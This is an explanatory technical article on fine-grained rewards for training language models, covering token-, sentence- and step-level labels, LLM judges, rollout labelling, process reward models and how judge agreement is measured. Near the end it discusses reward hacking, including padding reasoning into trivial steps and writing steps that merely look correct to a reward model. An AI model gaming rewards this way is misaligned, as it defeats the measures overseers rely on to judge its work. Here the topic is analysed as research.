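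For training, Li and colleagues pair the highest-scoring sentences of the winning response with the lowest-scoring sentences of the losing one. The scores rate individual sentences, so the pairs represent preferences that no judge expressed, and the paired sentences may deal with different points. The improvement over ordinary DPO was small. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Qwen2-7B won 30.3% of its comparisons with this method and 29.4% with ordinary DPO, with an uncertainty of about two points either way.

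### Minimal edits as labels

A judge can also edit the response, and a program can then identify what changed. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took the losing responses from AlpacaFarm, an existing set of comparisons, and improved each one with as few changes as possible. The abstract says "annotators" made the edits, and the method would work with people, but in the experiments Claude 2 made the edits and Claude judged the resulting models. The winning responses were not used, so the number of training pairs stayed the same.

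Their reward model gives every token a reward r_t, and the reward of a response is the average over its T tokens:

R = (1/T) × Σ r_t

The edited response counts as the winner, and its margin over the original goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing T_e and T_o for the lengths of the edited and original responses, the margin is

(1/T_e − 1/T_o) × Σ over unchanged tokens of r_t + (1/T_e) × Σ over new tokens of r_t − (1/T_o) × Σ over replaced tokens of r_t

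If both versions have the same length, and an unchanged token has the same reward in each, the first term vanishes. The loss then depends only on the edited tokens:

L ≈ −log σ( (1/T_e) × Σ over new tokens of r_t − (1/T_o) × Σ over replaced tokens of r_t )

Training on a preference for an edited response over the original raises the rewards of the new tokens and lowers those of the tokens they replaced. This turns a preference between two full responses into scores for individual tokens.

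Neither condition holds exactly in practice. Suppose an edit turns a 50-token response into one of 55 tokens and leaves 45 tokens unchanged. If each unchanged or new token has a reward of 1 and each replaced token has a reward of −1, the true margin is 0.20, but the shortened formula gives 0.28. A token's reward also depends on the text before it, so "in the solar system" may not get the same reward after "one of many moons" as after "the only moon". The definition of "unchanged" compares tokens at the same position, so under a literal reading, inserting one word near the beginning would make almost everything after it count as changed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously justify distributing the reward this way.

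They also assume that every edit is an improvement. The paper gives the example of an answer that wrongly lists iron among the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit corrects it to aluminium and rewrites a later sentence to match, but leaves the misspellings "minermal" and "ricks" in place. This matters little here because the loss treats the unchanged tokens as equal, not as correct.

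Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and measured how often Claude preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003:

| Training pairs | Reward | Win rate (± 1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | One per response | 46.5% |
| Original against edited | One per response | 51.2% |
| Original against edited | One per token | 51.6% |

The reported gain is 5.1 points, from 46.5% to 51.6%. Switching to edited pairs accounts for 4.7 of those points, and the token-level rewards added only 0.4, well within the margin of error. The token-level rewards may have sped up training, as PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four. The 46.5% comes from the AlpacaFarm paper, not a new run, so the comparison is fair only if the training and judging were the same. Claude may also favour answers from a model that learned from Claude's edits, and without human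 evaluation we can't tell how much this affected the result.

The reward model picked the better response 85.2% of the time when trained on edited pairs and 58.2% when trained on the original ones. Xu and colleagues think this explains the higher win rate. Part of the difference may reflect an easier task. Claude probably makes similar improvements repeatedly, whereas the responses in the original pairs differ in many ways at once. If the test pairs were also edits, a model could score well by recognising Claude's typical edits.

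*TLCR* (2024) uses edits to label tokens directly. GPT-4 sees both responses from a comparison in HH-RLHF, reasons about why one won, and minimally revises the loser. A program then computes the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. This aligns the two versions, so an inserted word doesn't disturb everything after it. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced are negative, tokens it put in are positive, and the rest are neutral. For the false sentence about the Moon, the result could be:

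| Version | Sentence | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | It is **the only moon** in the solar system that **does** this. | Bold tokens negative |
| Edited | It is **one of many moons** in the solar system that **do** this. | Bold tokens positive |

The word "does" was correct and had to change only because its subject became plural, but the program can't distinguish that edit from the correction of a false statement. *TLCR* calls the labels "token-level preference labels", though each one judges a single token.

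These labels are used to train a classifier that estimates the probability D that a token is positive, with targets of 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. The reward is 2D − 1, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.8 and one with 0.5 gets 0. Graded rewards make sense because the classifier receives only the text up to the token. After "It is the", the sentence could still continue with "same for most large moons", so a mild reward or penalty is appropriate. There is much less doubt once "only" appears.

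On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the model trained with graded rewards scored 5.04 and the one trained with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 scored 4.89. Ordinary PPO scored 4.68 with the original comparisons but only 4.21 with the edited pairs. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with edited pairs producing nearly all of the improvement without any token-level rewards. The two studies used different editors, prompts and starting models, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. At least one of the results probably won't generalise. Five annotators who chose among the outputs of four models for 100 prompts also preferred the model trained with graded rewards, giving it 45% of their votes.

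The model wrote longer responses when it was trained without negative rewards, since more positive tokens earned more reward, and shorter ones when it was trained without positive rewards, since fewer negative tokens meant a smaller penalty. A critic that marks only faults therefore risks making responses too short, although Cao and colleagues used their critics alongside a reward for the whole text, which could counteract this.

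The classifier in *TLCR* matched 81.4% of held-out labels. Those labels, like the training labels, came from GPT-4's edits, and no person labelled a token, so the figure measures how well the classifier predicts GPT-4's edits. *TLCR* nonetheless treats it as evidence of agreement with human preferences at the token level.

### Judges that name the first wrong step

A judge can locate the first error in a worked solution by giving its step number. The prompt contains the problem, the numbered steps, and instructions to check each step in order, explain the findings, and end with the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For the shop that bought 72 mugs and broke 5, a correct output would explain that 72 − 5 is 67, not 65, and end with "2". The program then labels step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect. It can mark the later steps incorrect or leave them unlabeled.

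If a judge identifies a mistaken step only by its number, a program can parse the answer easily but can't detect a wrong number. For example, if the judge counts from 1 and the program counts from 0, the program reads "2" as the third step and labels the second step, where the mistake is, as correct. If the judge must also copy out the step, the program can reject answers in which the text and number don't match.

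If the program cuts solutions at blank lines, it merges steps 1 and 2 when they share a paragraph, and the correct multiplication in step 1 gets the same label as the bad subtraction in step 2. The judge can also merge steps by discussing two together in its critique, and its later step numbers may then be wrong. Asking for a verdict on every numbered step lets the program detect this by counting the verdicts. Some merging may be worth accepting in very long solutions, as it was for He and colleagues.

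Instead of prompting a general-purpose model, some developers train a judge to reason before it scores. *Text2Grad* used GPT-4o's labels to train a smaller judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to write both the critique and the spans. Wang and colleagues argue that such a judge should above all avoid false marks, since a missed token gets 0 while a wrong sign pushes training in the wrong direction. By their own standard, the judge's results on open questions are weak. GPT-4o had marked as poor only 46% of the tokens that the judge marked as poor, and the judge found 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. On code, the figures were much better, at 84% and 71%.

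*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) combines solver and judge in one model, which writes a critique of its own reasoning as it goes. In one experiment, the verdicts on steps also served as rewards. For step n of a solution, the additional training signal is

A_n = Σ over later steps m > n of (s_m − mean) / standard deviation

where s_m is the critique's score for step m, and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps in a group of sampled solutions. Half of this value is added to the usual signal for the whole solution.

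This method can give the largest penalty to a correct step, as the mug solution shows. Suppose the critique scores correct steps as 1 and incorrect steps as 0, and counts every step after the first error as incorrect. If the group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, step 1, the only correct step, has a normalised score of 0.8, and the other four have −1.2 each. Because the sum covers only later steps, step 1 gets 4 × −1.2 = −4.8, while the mistake in step 2 gets −3.6. If the sum included each step's own score, step 1 would get −4.0 and step 2 would get −4.8, so the mistake would get the larger penalty. These misplaced penalties may even out over many samples, as undeserved penalties on whole responses tend to, but the training signal is much less precise than the verdicts it came from.

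The share of problems solved in one attempt rose by 1.2%, but the share solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5%.

### Checks on the judge

Running the judge several times and taking a vote removes some random mistakes. For first-error labels, the program can take the most common step number. For spans, it can count votes for each token. Suppose three runs on the third Moon sentence mark "only", "the only moon in the solar system", and the entire sentence. The word "only" gets three votes, the rest of the phrase gets two, and the other words get one. A majority rule keeps the phrase, and a unanimity rule keeps just "only". The program could also use the share of votes as a graded label.

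If a judge is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, a majority of five runs is right 84% of the time. But a single model's errors are often not independent. If the model wrongly treats the Moon as unique in this respect, it will probably approve the false sentence in all five runs.

Using different models reduces this risk. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that reveal private information in emails and other messages, used three models from different developers to choose examples for human annotation. The models judged pairs of candidate messages, and a pair was kept only if all three found both messages sensible and agreed that at least one leaked something sensitive, and a majority agreed on which was better. This filter gives cleaner examples, but it also discards any leak that only one of the models would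 notice, and a trainer may need those examples to improve a judge on hard cases.

Different models may also share a misconception, which better information can help correct. On code, GPT-4o received the test results and error messages along with the solution, so it had to find the cause of a failure that the tests had already established. *TLCR* provides the winning response as a guide. For mathematics, the prompt can include the right answer or a full reference solution, though a full solution may steer a judge, human or LLM, towards one approach.

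Human annotations can also guide an LLM judge. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of messages. Annotators recorded which message they preferred, whether each one leaked private information or left out something the task needed, and why. When the judge compares two new messages for the same task, its prompt includes the old pair and its annotations. The judge scores each new pair from −2 to +2 in both orders, and averaging the two scores removes any preference for whichever message comes first. A message's reward is its average margin over the others in its group.

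Tamber and colleagues report that the annotations made the judges more reliable, and that giving a judge the annotations can work better than training it on them. Their labels apply to whole messages, but the idea should extend to spans. If a person had marked the error in an earlier answer about the Moon and noted that Ganymede and Titan also keep one face to their planets, a judge given that note would be much less likely to miss the same error in a new answer. However, the annotations must belong to the same prompt, so people have to annotate at least two responses to every prompt the trainer wants to use.

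## Finer signals inferred without new labels

Fine-grained labels cost money whether people or LLM judges write them, so they are worth collecting only if they work better than signals derived from existing data. Researchers have derived scores for tokens, sentences or steps from whole-response comparisons, which are plentiful, and from the known answers that come with many maths problems. Each method assumes something about how the quality of a part relates to the quality of the whole, and researchers usually can't tell from the original data if that assumption is false.

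### Dividing a comparison among the parts

A reward model can score every token, combine the scores into a total for the response, and learn from ordinary comparisons by fitting the totals. Nobody tells it which tokens were good. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, use token scores between 0 and 1 and set out four ways to combine them:

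| Combination | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Sum | Every token adds quality, so length helps |
| Average | Length doesn't matter |
| Soft maximum | A few excellent tokens decide |
| Soft minimum | A few bad tokens decide |

Summing the token scores ranks 20 tokens at 0.4 above 10 tokens at 0.6, with totals of 8 and 6, while averaging them reverses the order. The soft minimum seems closest to how the labeller judged the Moon answer, which lost because of one false claim. But the developer picks the formula before training starts, and the same comparisons will produce different token scores under each formula.

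In a January 2025 update, Yang and colleagues report that a follow-up study used such rewards in PPO with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model scored 49.3 on the Arena-Hard benchmark with token rewards and 36.6 with one reward per response. The researchers still consider single tokens too fine a unit, and the follow-up proposes rewarding longer segments that are complete in meaning.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) works with sentences. The reward of a sentence is the change it makes to the score of the text so far:

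reward of sentence i = s(first i sentences) − s(first i − 1 sentences)

The response's total is a weighted sum of these rewards, and the model learns the weights along with the scores. If the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel out and the method would have no benefit. Suppose the Moon prompt alone scores 0, and the text scores 1, 1.5, 0 and 0.6 after each of the four sentences. The sentence rewards are then 1, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.6, which add up to 0.6. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.6 give the same total but assign all the credit to sentence 4. With unequal weights, the intermediate scores affect the total, but a comparison still constrains only the total.

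The sentence-level model predicted the preferred response 2.7% more accurately than a response-level model on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The gain from using it in training is less clear. A judge model preferred the language model trained with sentence rewards to the one trained with response rewards 58.5% of the time, but only 51.4% after correcting for response length. The comparison used 805 prompts, so chance could easily explain the second figure.

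The researchers also computed sentence rewards from an ordinary response-level model by taking differences between its scores for unfinished text. The resulting language model lost to theirs 76.5% of the time. They attribute this to errors in scoring incomplete responses, which fits Rashid and colleagues' theorem that training on complete responses leaves prefix scores unconstrained.

### Token rewards inside a DPO model

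A model trained with DPO already contains a score for every token, because the DPO reward for a response is a sum of terms of the form

r_t = β × log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where y_t is the token, x is the prompt, y_<t is the text before the token, and π and π_ref are the trained and reference models. If training raises the probability of "one" after "It is" from 0.3 to 0.6 and β is 0.1, the token's reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07.

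If training reaches the exact optimum, this reward has a definite meaning. It equals V(text including the token) − V(text before it), where

V(text) = β × log( average of e^(R/β) )

Here R is the reward of a finished response, and the average covers the reference model's continuations of the text. The formula gives a prefix a value between the average reward of its continuations and the highest reward among them. Take prefix P again, which leads to a response worth 0.9 in 10% of cases and 0.2 otherwise, and prefix Q, which always leads to a response worth 0.5. With β at 1, V(P) is 0.30, so Q is better. With β at 0.1, V(P) is 0.67, so P is better. Developers choose β to limit drift, but it also affects which tokens get credit.

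Real training stops short of that optimum, and the data constrain only the differences between totals. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows three cases in which DPO's token rewards were wrong. In one, the correct answer was "one dog", and DPO gave a positive reward to an incorrect answer. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their own method, so the examples show that such mistakes occur but not how often. They knew of no benchmark for measuring the frequency.

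Their alternative, contrastive prompting, uses the model's response to two instructions. Both prompts contain the original answer. One asks for a version that is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and the other asks for a worse version. A program then checks how probable each token of the original answer is under each prompt:

r̂_t = σ( log( p_better(y_t) / p_worse(y_t) ) ) − 0.5

If "the" (as in "the only moon") has a probability of 0.2 under the first prompt and 0.6 under the second, its reward is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. This requires no human label or written critique, but the model must be able to detect the fault. If the model has learned that the Moon is unique, it would probably reward the false claim.

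T-REG keeps the DPO loss and adds a term that makes tokens with positive r̂ more likely and those with negative r̂ less likely. The researchers also tried the same term with token rewards from a DPO model. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 35.9% |
| DPO plus its own token rewards | 49.8% | 36.9% |
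| DPO plus contrastive rewards | 50.8% | 40.3% |

The contrastive prompts accounted for most of the gain on Arena-Hard but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. For Gemma-2-9B, contrastive rewards added only 1.4 and 1.6 points to DPO.

### Good totals with bad parts

All of these methods learn from totals, and researchers usually test them on totals too. A reward model can pass such a test while misjudging the parts. For example, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared two reward models with 72 billion parameters, one trained on whole solutions and one on steps. When each model chose the best of eight solutions on seven maths benchmarks, the chosen answers were right 68.9% of the time for the model trained on whole solutions and 69.3% for the one trained on steps.

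The researchers also used ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, so a model can't do well by approving everything. The whole-solution model scored 38.9 and the step model 78.3. The test puts the whole-solution model at somewhat of a disadvantage because it had to score unfinished solutions, but a trainer would also use it that way to get step scores.

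A direct test for prose would check whether the lowest-scoring sentence is the one people marked as faulty. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators both compared responses and marked spans, so their data would allow a small version of this test.

### Working back from final answers

When a problem has a known answer, a program can label a step without judging its content. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses rollout labelling, which cuts a solution off after the step and has a second model, the completer, finish it several times. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 if none do.

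Take another attempt at the mug problem, where the correct profit is $119. The completer continues eight times from each step:

| Step | Judged by itself | Continuations that reach $119 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. 72 − 5 = 67 mugs to sell | Correct | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3. 67 × $5 = $325 in sales | Wrong (it should be $335) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The hard label marks step 3 as correct although it is wrong. The successful continuation may have rechecked the multiplication, or it may have made a second mistake that cancelled the first. The soft label separates the two steps, but it isn't the probability that a step is correct. Step 2 contains no error but scores only 0.75 because two of its eight continuations failed later. The estimate is also rough, since six successes in eight samples are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 97%.

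More continuations make a hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, at least one continuation succeeds 19% of the time with four continuations and 34% of the time with eight. Math-Shepherd reports that hard labels became less accurate beyond four continuations. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the completer can finish from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the correct step gets a 0.

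Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more successes before calling a step correct, but every stricter threshold made the reward model worse, presumably because stricter rules reject too many correct steps on hard problems. They recommend keeping the one-success rule.

Rollout labels reflect a particular completer's chances of reaching the right answer from a given step, so they depend on that model's ability. Math-Shepherd reported that larger completers produced better labels. That may not hold for newer reasoning models, which often notice and fix mistakes. If a completer recovered from nearly every mistake, it would label nearly every step as right.

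For all their faults, these labels were useful in training. The Math-Shepherd researchers trained one reward model on step labels and another on whether final answers were right, then used each in PPO:

| Model | Test | Before PPO | Final-answer reward model | Step reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
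| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

The gaps are small, but the step rewards did better in all four comparisons. Each method could use the same known answers, so the improvement came from extra computation rather than extra annotation.

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the continuations. It labels every step correct if the final answer is right and incorrect otherwise. Many of these labels are wrong. In the earlier mug solution, all five steps would be labeled correct because the two errors cancel.

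To limit the damage, their model predicts three probabilities for each step, "right", "wrong" and a buffer for uncertain cases. During training, the program sometimes adds the buffer to the probability of the assigned label, which reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a doubtful label. Suppose a correct step is labelled "wrong" because it comes from a failed solution, and the model gives it 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for the buffer. The loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30, without the buffer and −log 0.4, or 0.92, with it. The program decides at random whether to add the buffer, using the buffer's own probability. If it always added the buffer, the model could put everything into it and learn nothing.

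The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight because its correctness is most closely tied to the final answer. In an experiment with a fifth of the data, the ProcessBench score was 28.5 with neither the random buffer nor the extra weight, 34.3 with the random buffer alone, and 49.1 with both.

### Bought labels against inferred ones

Zhang and colleagues provide the most informative comparison. They trained similar reward models on step labels from different sources. The LLM judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the human labels came from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset.

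| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because the judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions. The human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench, with the fewest samples. They came only from MATH problems, but their advantage extended to harder problems. On OlympiadBench problems, the F1 scores were 50.7 for the human labels, 39.4 for the judge's labels and 19.4 for the larger set of rollout labels.

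ProcessBench favors human labels over labels from rollouts because its task is to find the first error, which annotators marked in most of PRM800K but which rollouts don't estimate.

The ranking of the models trained on the Qwen team's rollouts, the judge's labels and the human labels reverses when the models choose among eight solutions. The differences are small, though, and simple majority voting beat all three at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues note that this test counts only final answers, so it penalises a reward model for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. On ProcessBench solutions of that kind, the model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it 3.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that several public step-scoring models gave their lowest score to the final step in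 more than 40% of solutions, so these models seem to have learned mainly to check answers.

For picking an answer, then, human step labels offered no visible advantage over inferred ones. They were much better for finding flawed reasoning.

Math-Shepherd reports more favourable results for rollouts. Its reward model chose better solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. But it had four times as much training data, and PRM800K labels solutions from a GPT-4 model, while the test solutions came from open models with a different style. The paper acknowledges both points and leaves a full comparison to later work.

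FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 for the model trained on human labels and far above the 28.9 for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollouts. Sun and colleagues' figures for the other two models match those of Zhang and colleagues exactly, so this result adds a model to the same comparison rather than independently replicating it. FreePRM's score also fluctuated, from 49.1 with 20% of its training data to 41.7 with 40%, so the 3.5-point gap from human labels is weak evidence of a real difference. Part of its lead over rollouts may reflect how readily each model reports an error. On the hardest problems, the rollout model found 4% of errors and approved 95% of sound solutions, while FreePRM found 28% and approved 73%.

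None of these three comparisons used equal budgets. The same money would buy far more rollouts than human labels, and rollout labels improved with scale, from 28.9 to 40.1, although the two datasets also differed in other ways. The comparisons also test models that judge solutions, so they don't show how well a language model would learn from each kind of label. Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment had better controls because it used identical solutions, but a model supplied the step labels. A decisive experiment would spend equal amounts on human labels and rollouts for the same solutions, then train a language model on each.

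Combining two automatic sources may be the strongest alternative to human labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the LLM judge agreed on where the error was. A reward model trained on the remaining 40% or so of the data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model used the same filter and scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 from human labels, though it was probably trained on much more data. Agreement between rollouts and judges is informative partly because they make different kinds of mistakes.

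### Why reasoning models learn from final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model of that name, describes training without any learned step scores. For maths, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. A second reward, with the same weight, covers the format of the response. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each question and computes for each one

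A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all 16 answers follow the format and 4 of them are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same value. Although this divides credit crudely, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained purely in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

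DeepSeek rejected learned reward models for reasoning, both for steps and for whole answers. The main reason given in its report is reward hacking, in which the language model finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also require more computing power and complicate the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from DeepSeek's report, adds two reasons for dropping an early attempt with process reward models: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge.

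Those two reasons count specifically against step labels, but reward hacking applies to any learned score. For general tasks such as helpfulness, DeepSeek used reward models on whole responses, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps of its final stage, because longer use could lead to hacking. DeepSeek's experience is therefore better evidence for preferring checks by a program to learned scores than for preferring coarse rewards to fine ones.

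*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as another reason, that a model rewarded for every step wouldn't have learned to correct itself. It offers no experiment to support this, but the danger is real where labels penalise corrections, as they do under the rule of Uesato and colleagues.

Step rewards can also be hacked in ways that a single final reward can't. If a trainer adds up step scores, five steps at 0.9 each total 4.5, while the same reasoning split into ten trivial steps at 0.9 each totals 9. Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next, as Wu and colleagues did for toxicity, avoids this. But it doesn't stop a language model from learning to write steps that look correct to the reward model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes.

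The Math-Shepherd results contain a possible sign of this. Before PPO, using the step reward model to choose among 256 solutions beat majority voting on 500 MATH problems, 37.3% to 35.1%. After PPO with step rewards, it lost, 41.1% to 42.3%. A language model that had learned to exploit the reward model would produce this pattern, since its wrong solutions would also score well. Math-Shepherd suggests instead that the reward model was too weak to judge the improved language model. In support of this explanation, the final-answer reward model also fell behind majority voting, at 41.3%, although it was not used in that training. Gaps of about one point on 500 problems could also be chance, and on GSM8K the step reward model stayed ahead.

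Later evidence on step rewards is mixed. The *Stepwise Think-Critique* experiment showed a small gain on one measure and a small loss on another.

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all earn the same accuracy reward, so final-answer rewards give the model no information about how to solve the problem. Step labels could still distinguish an attempt that failed on its last line from one that failed on its first. Rollouts might not help, because most steps would get a 0 if the completer can't solve the problem. Labels from someone who can judge the step itself are therefore most useful here.

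## How LLM labels compare with human labels

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by measuring how often its labels match human labels. This agreement rate is easy to calculate, but it can make a useless judge look good. Suppose people find errors in 10 of 100 sentences. A judge that approves every sentence misses every error but still agrees with people on 90% of the sentences.

### Measures of agreement

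Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of labels that would match if each labeller kept their overall approval rate but assigned approvals at random. In the example, people approve 90% of the sentences and the judge approves all of them, so chance agreement is 90%. Observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. A judge that found 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly flagged 2 sound sentences would agree with people 96% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, which gives a kappa of 0.78.

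For the human marks that Wu and colleagues collected, raw agreement was 83% on irrelevance and 92% on factual errors. The corrected values depend on how often workers flagged something. If both workers in a pair flagged the same share, kappa would be:

| Assumed share flagged | Kappa for irrelevance (83% raw) | Kappa for factual errors (92% raw) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
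| 30% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.84 |

In the data Wu and colleagues used for their reward models, about half of the sub-sentences were irrelevant and 32% of the sentences had a factual error. Those rates suggest a kappa of about 0.66 for irrelevance and 0.82 for factual errors. The kappa for factual errors may be a little high because they left some sentences out of that dataset, but it would still be 0.75 if the error rate were 20%.

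ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed items and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 0%. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the same two numbers, gives that judge 50%. The standard F1 instead combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right. The two F1 scores differ greatly when errors are rare. If a judge finds 6 of the 10 errors in the example and also flags 9 of the 90 sound sentences, its ProcessBench F1 is 72% and its standard F1 is 48%. A trainer who turns flags into penalties should care about the standard F1, since 9 of the 15 penalties would fall on sound sentences.

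First-error labels are even stricter, because the judge must name the exact step. The first mistake in the mug solution is at step 2. A judge that named step 3 would get no credit, even though the step labels implied by its answer would match the human labels on four of the five steps.

### How consistent people are

An LLM judge can't be expected to match human preferences perfectly when people don't always repeat their own. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called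 it slightly better. Answering "about the same" the second time counted as a change, so picking one of the five options at random would have matched the first preference 40% of the time. These rates are rough because only ten people repeated the task.

On clear preferences, a judge can match people's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose each person has a settled preference and expresses it 85% of the time. Two of their answers will match in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, but a judge that always knew the settled preference would match 85% of their answers.

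In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the LLM judge matched users' choices on 59.6% of pairs with a clear preference. It had the query, the memories and both responses, but no worked examples. A simple model fitted to other participants' choices reached 72.8%. Human inconsistency therefore explains only part of the judge's errors, because the simple model predicted the same users' choices more accurately. Automatic judges also chose the personalised response substantially more often than users did.

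### Steps of mathematical reasoning

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected first-error labels on 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam. Three of them labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more annotators, one at a time, until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if three never did. About 30% of solutions dropped out during annotation. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, so they probably agreed on less than half of the original set.

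Zheng and colleagues give no score for a single expert, but their counts of annotators per solution allow an estimate. If a solution needed five annotators, for example, three votes match the final label and two don't. The table compares the share of matching votes with the accuracy of two models, using a breakdown published by Zhang and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure is for solutions with an error and the second is for solutions without one.

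| Problems | Experts' votes | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 87% / 98% | 89% / 98% | 70% / 91% |
| MATH (competition) | 84% / 96% | 84% / 95% | 54% / 77% |
| OlympiadBench | 81% / 93% | 80% / 96% | 46% / 58% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 79% / 92% | 75% / 92% | 45% / 66% |

By this estimate, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, was already about as reliable as one expert at finding the first error. The comparison favours the experts, because their votes determined the final label and they had reference solutions, which the models did not. It covers only the solutions for which the experts eventually agreed on a label, since the ones they discarded have no human label to compare against.

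*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for models. To build the test, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to include a fault, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a redundant step. The test has 83,456 step labels, and judges must assess every step. On a scale where random labels score 50, people scored 83.8 and the best models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 68.8.

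Part of the gap comes from how faults are defined. A redundant step counts as a fault but is still mathematically correct, so a reward model trained to check correctness is likely to approve it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest of the trained reward models overall, scored 50.4 on redundancy, no better than random. But o1-mini also trailed people by 12 points in the categories that cover outright mistakes, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap. The planted errors may also differ from those that models make unprompted, so the result may not fully apply to labelling real solutions.

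*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used real errors by stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which are open-ended, such as proofs. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions using the official solutions as a guide, and reviewers checked the labels in three rounds. A step counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or used a claim without enough justification. By this strict standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

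| Judge | All steps, balanced accuracy | All steps, F1 (harmonic mean) | First error, F1 (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
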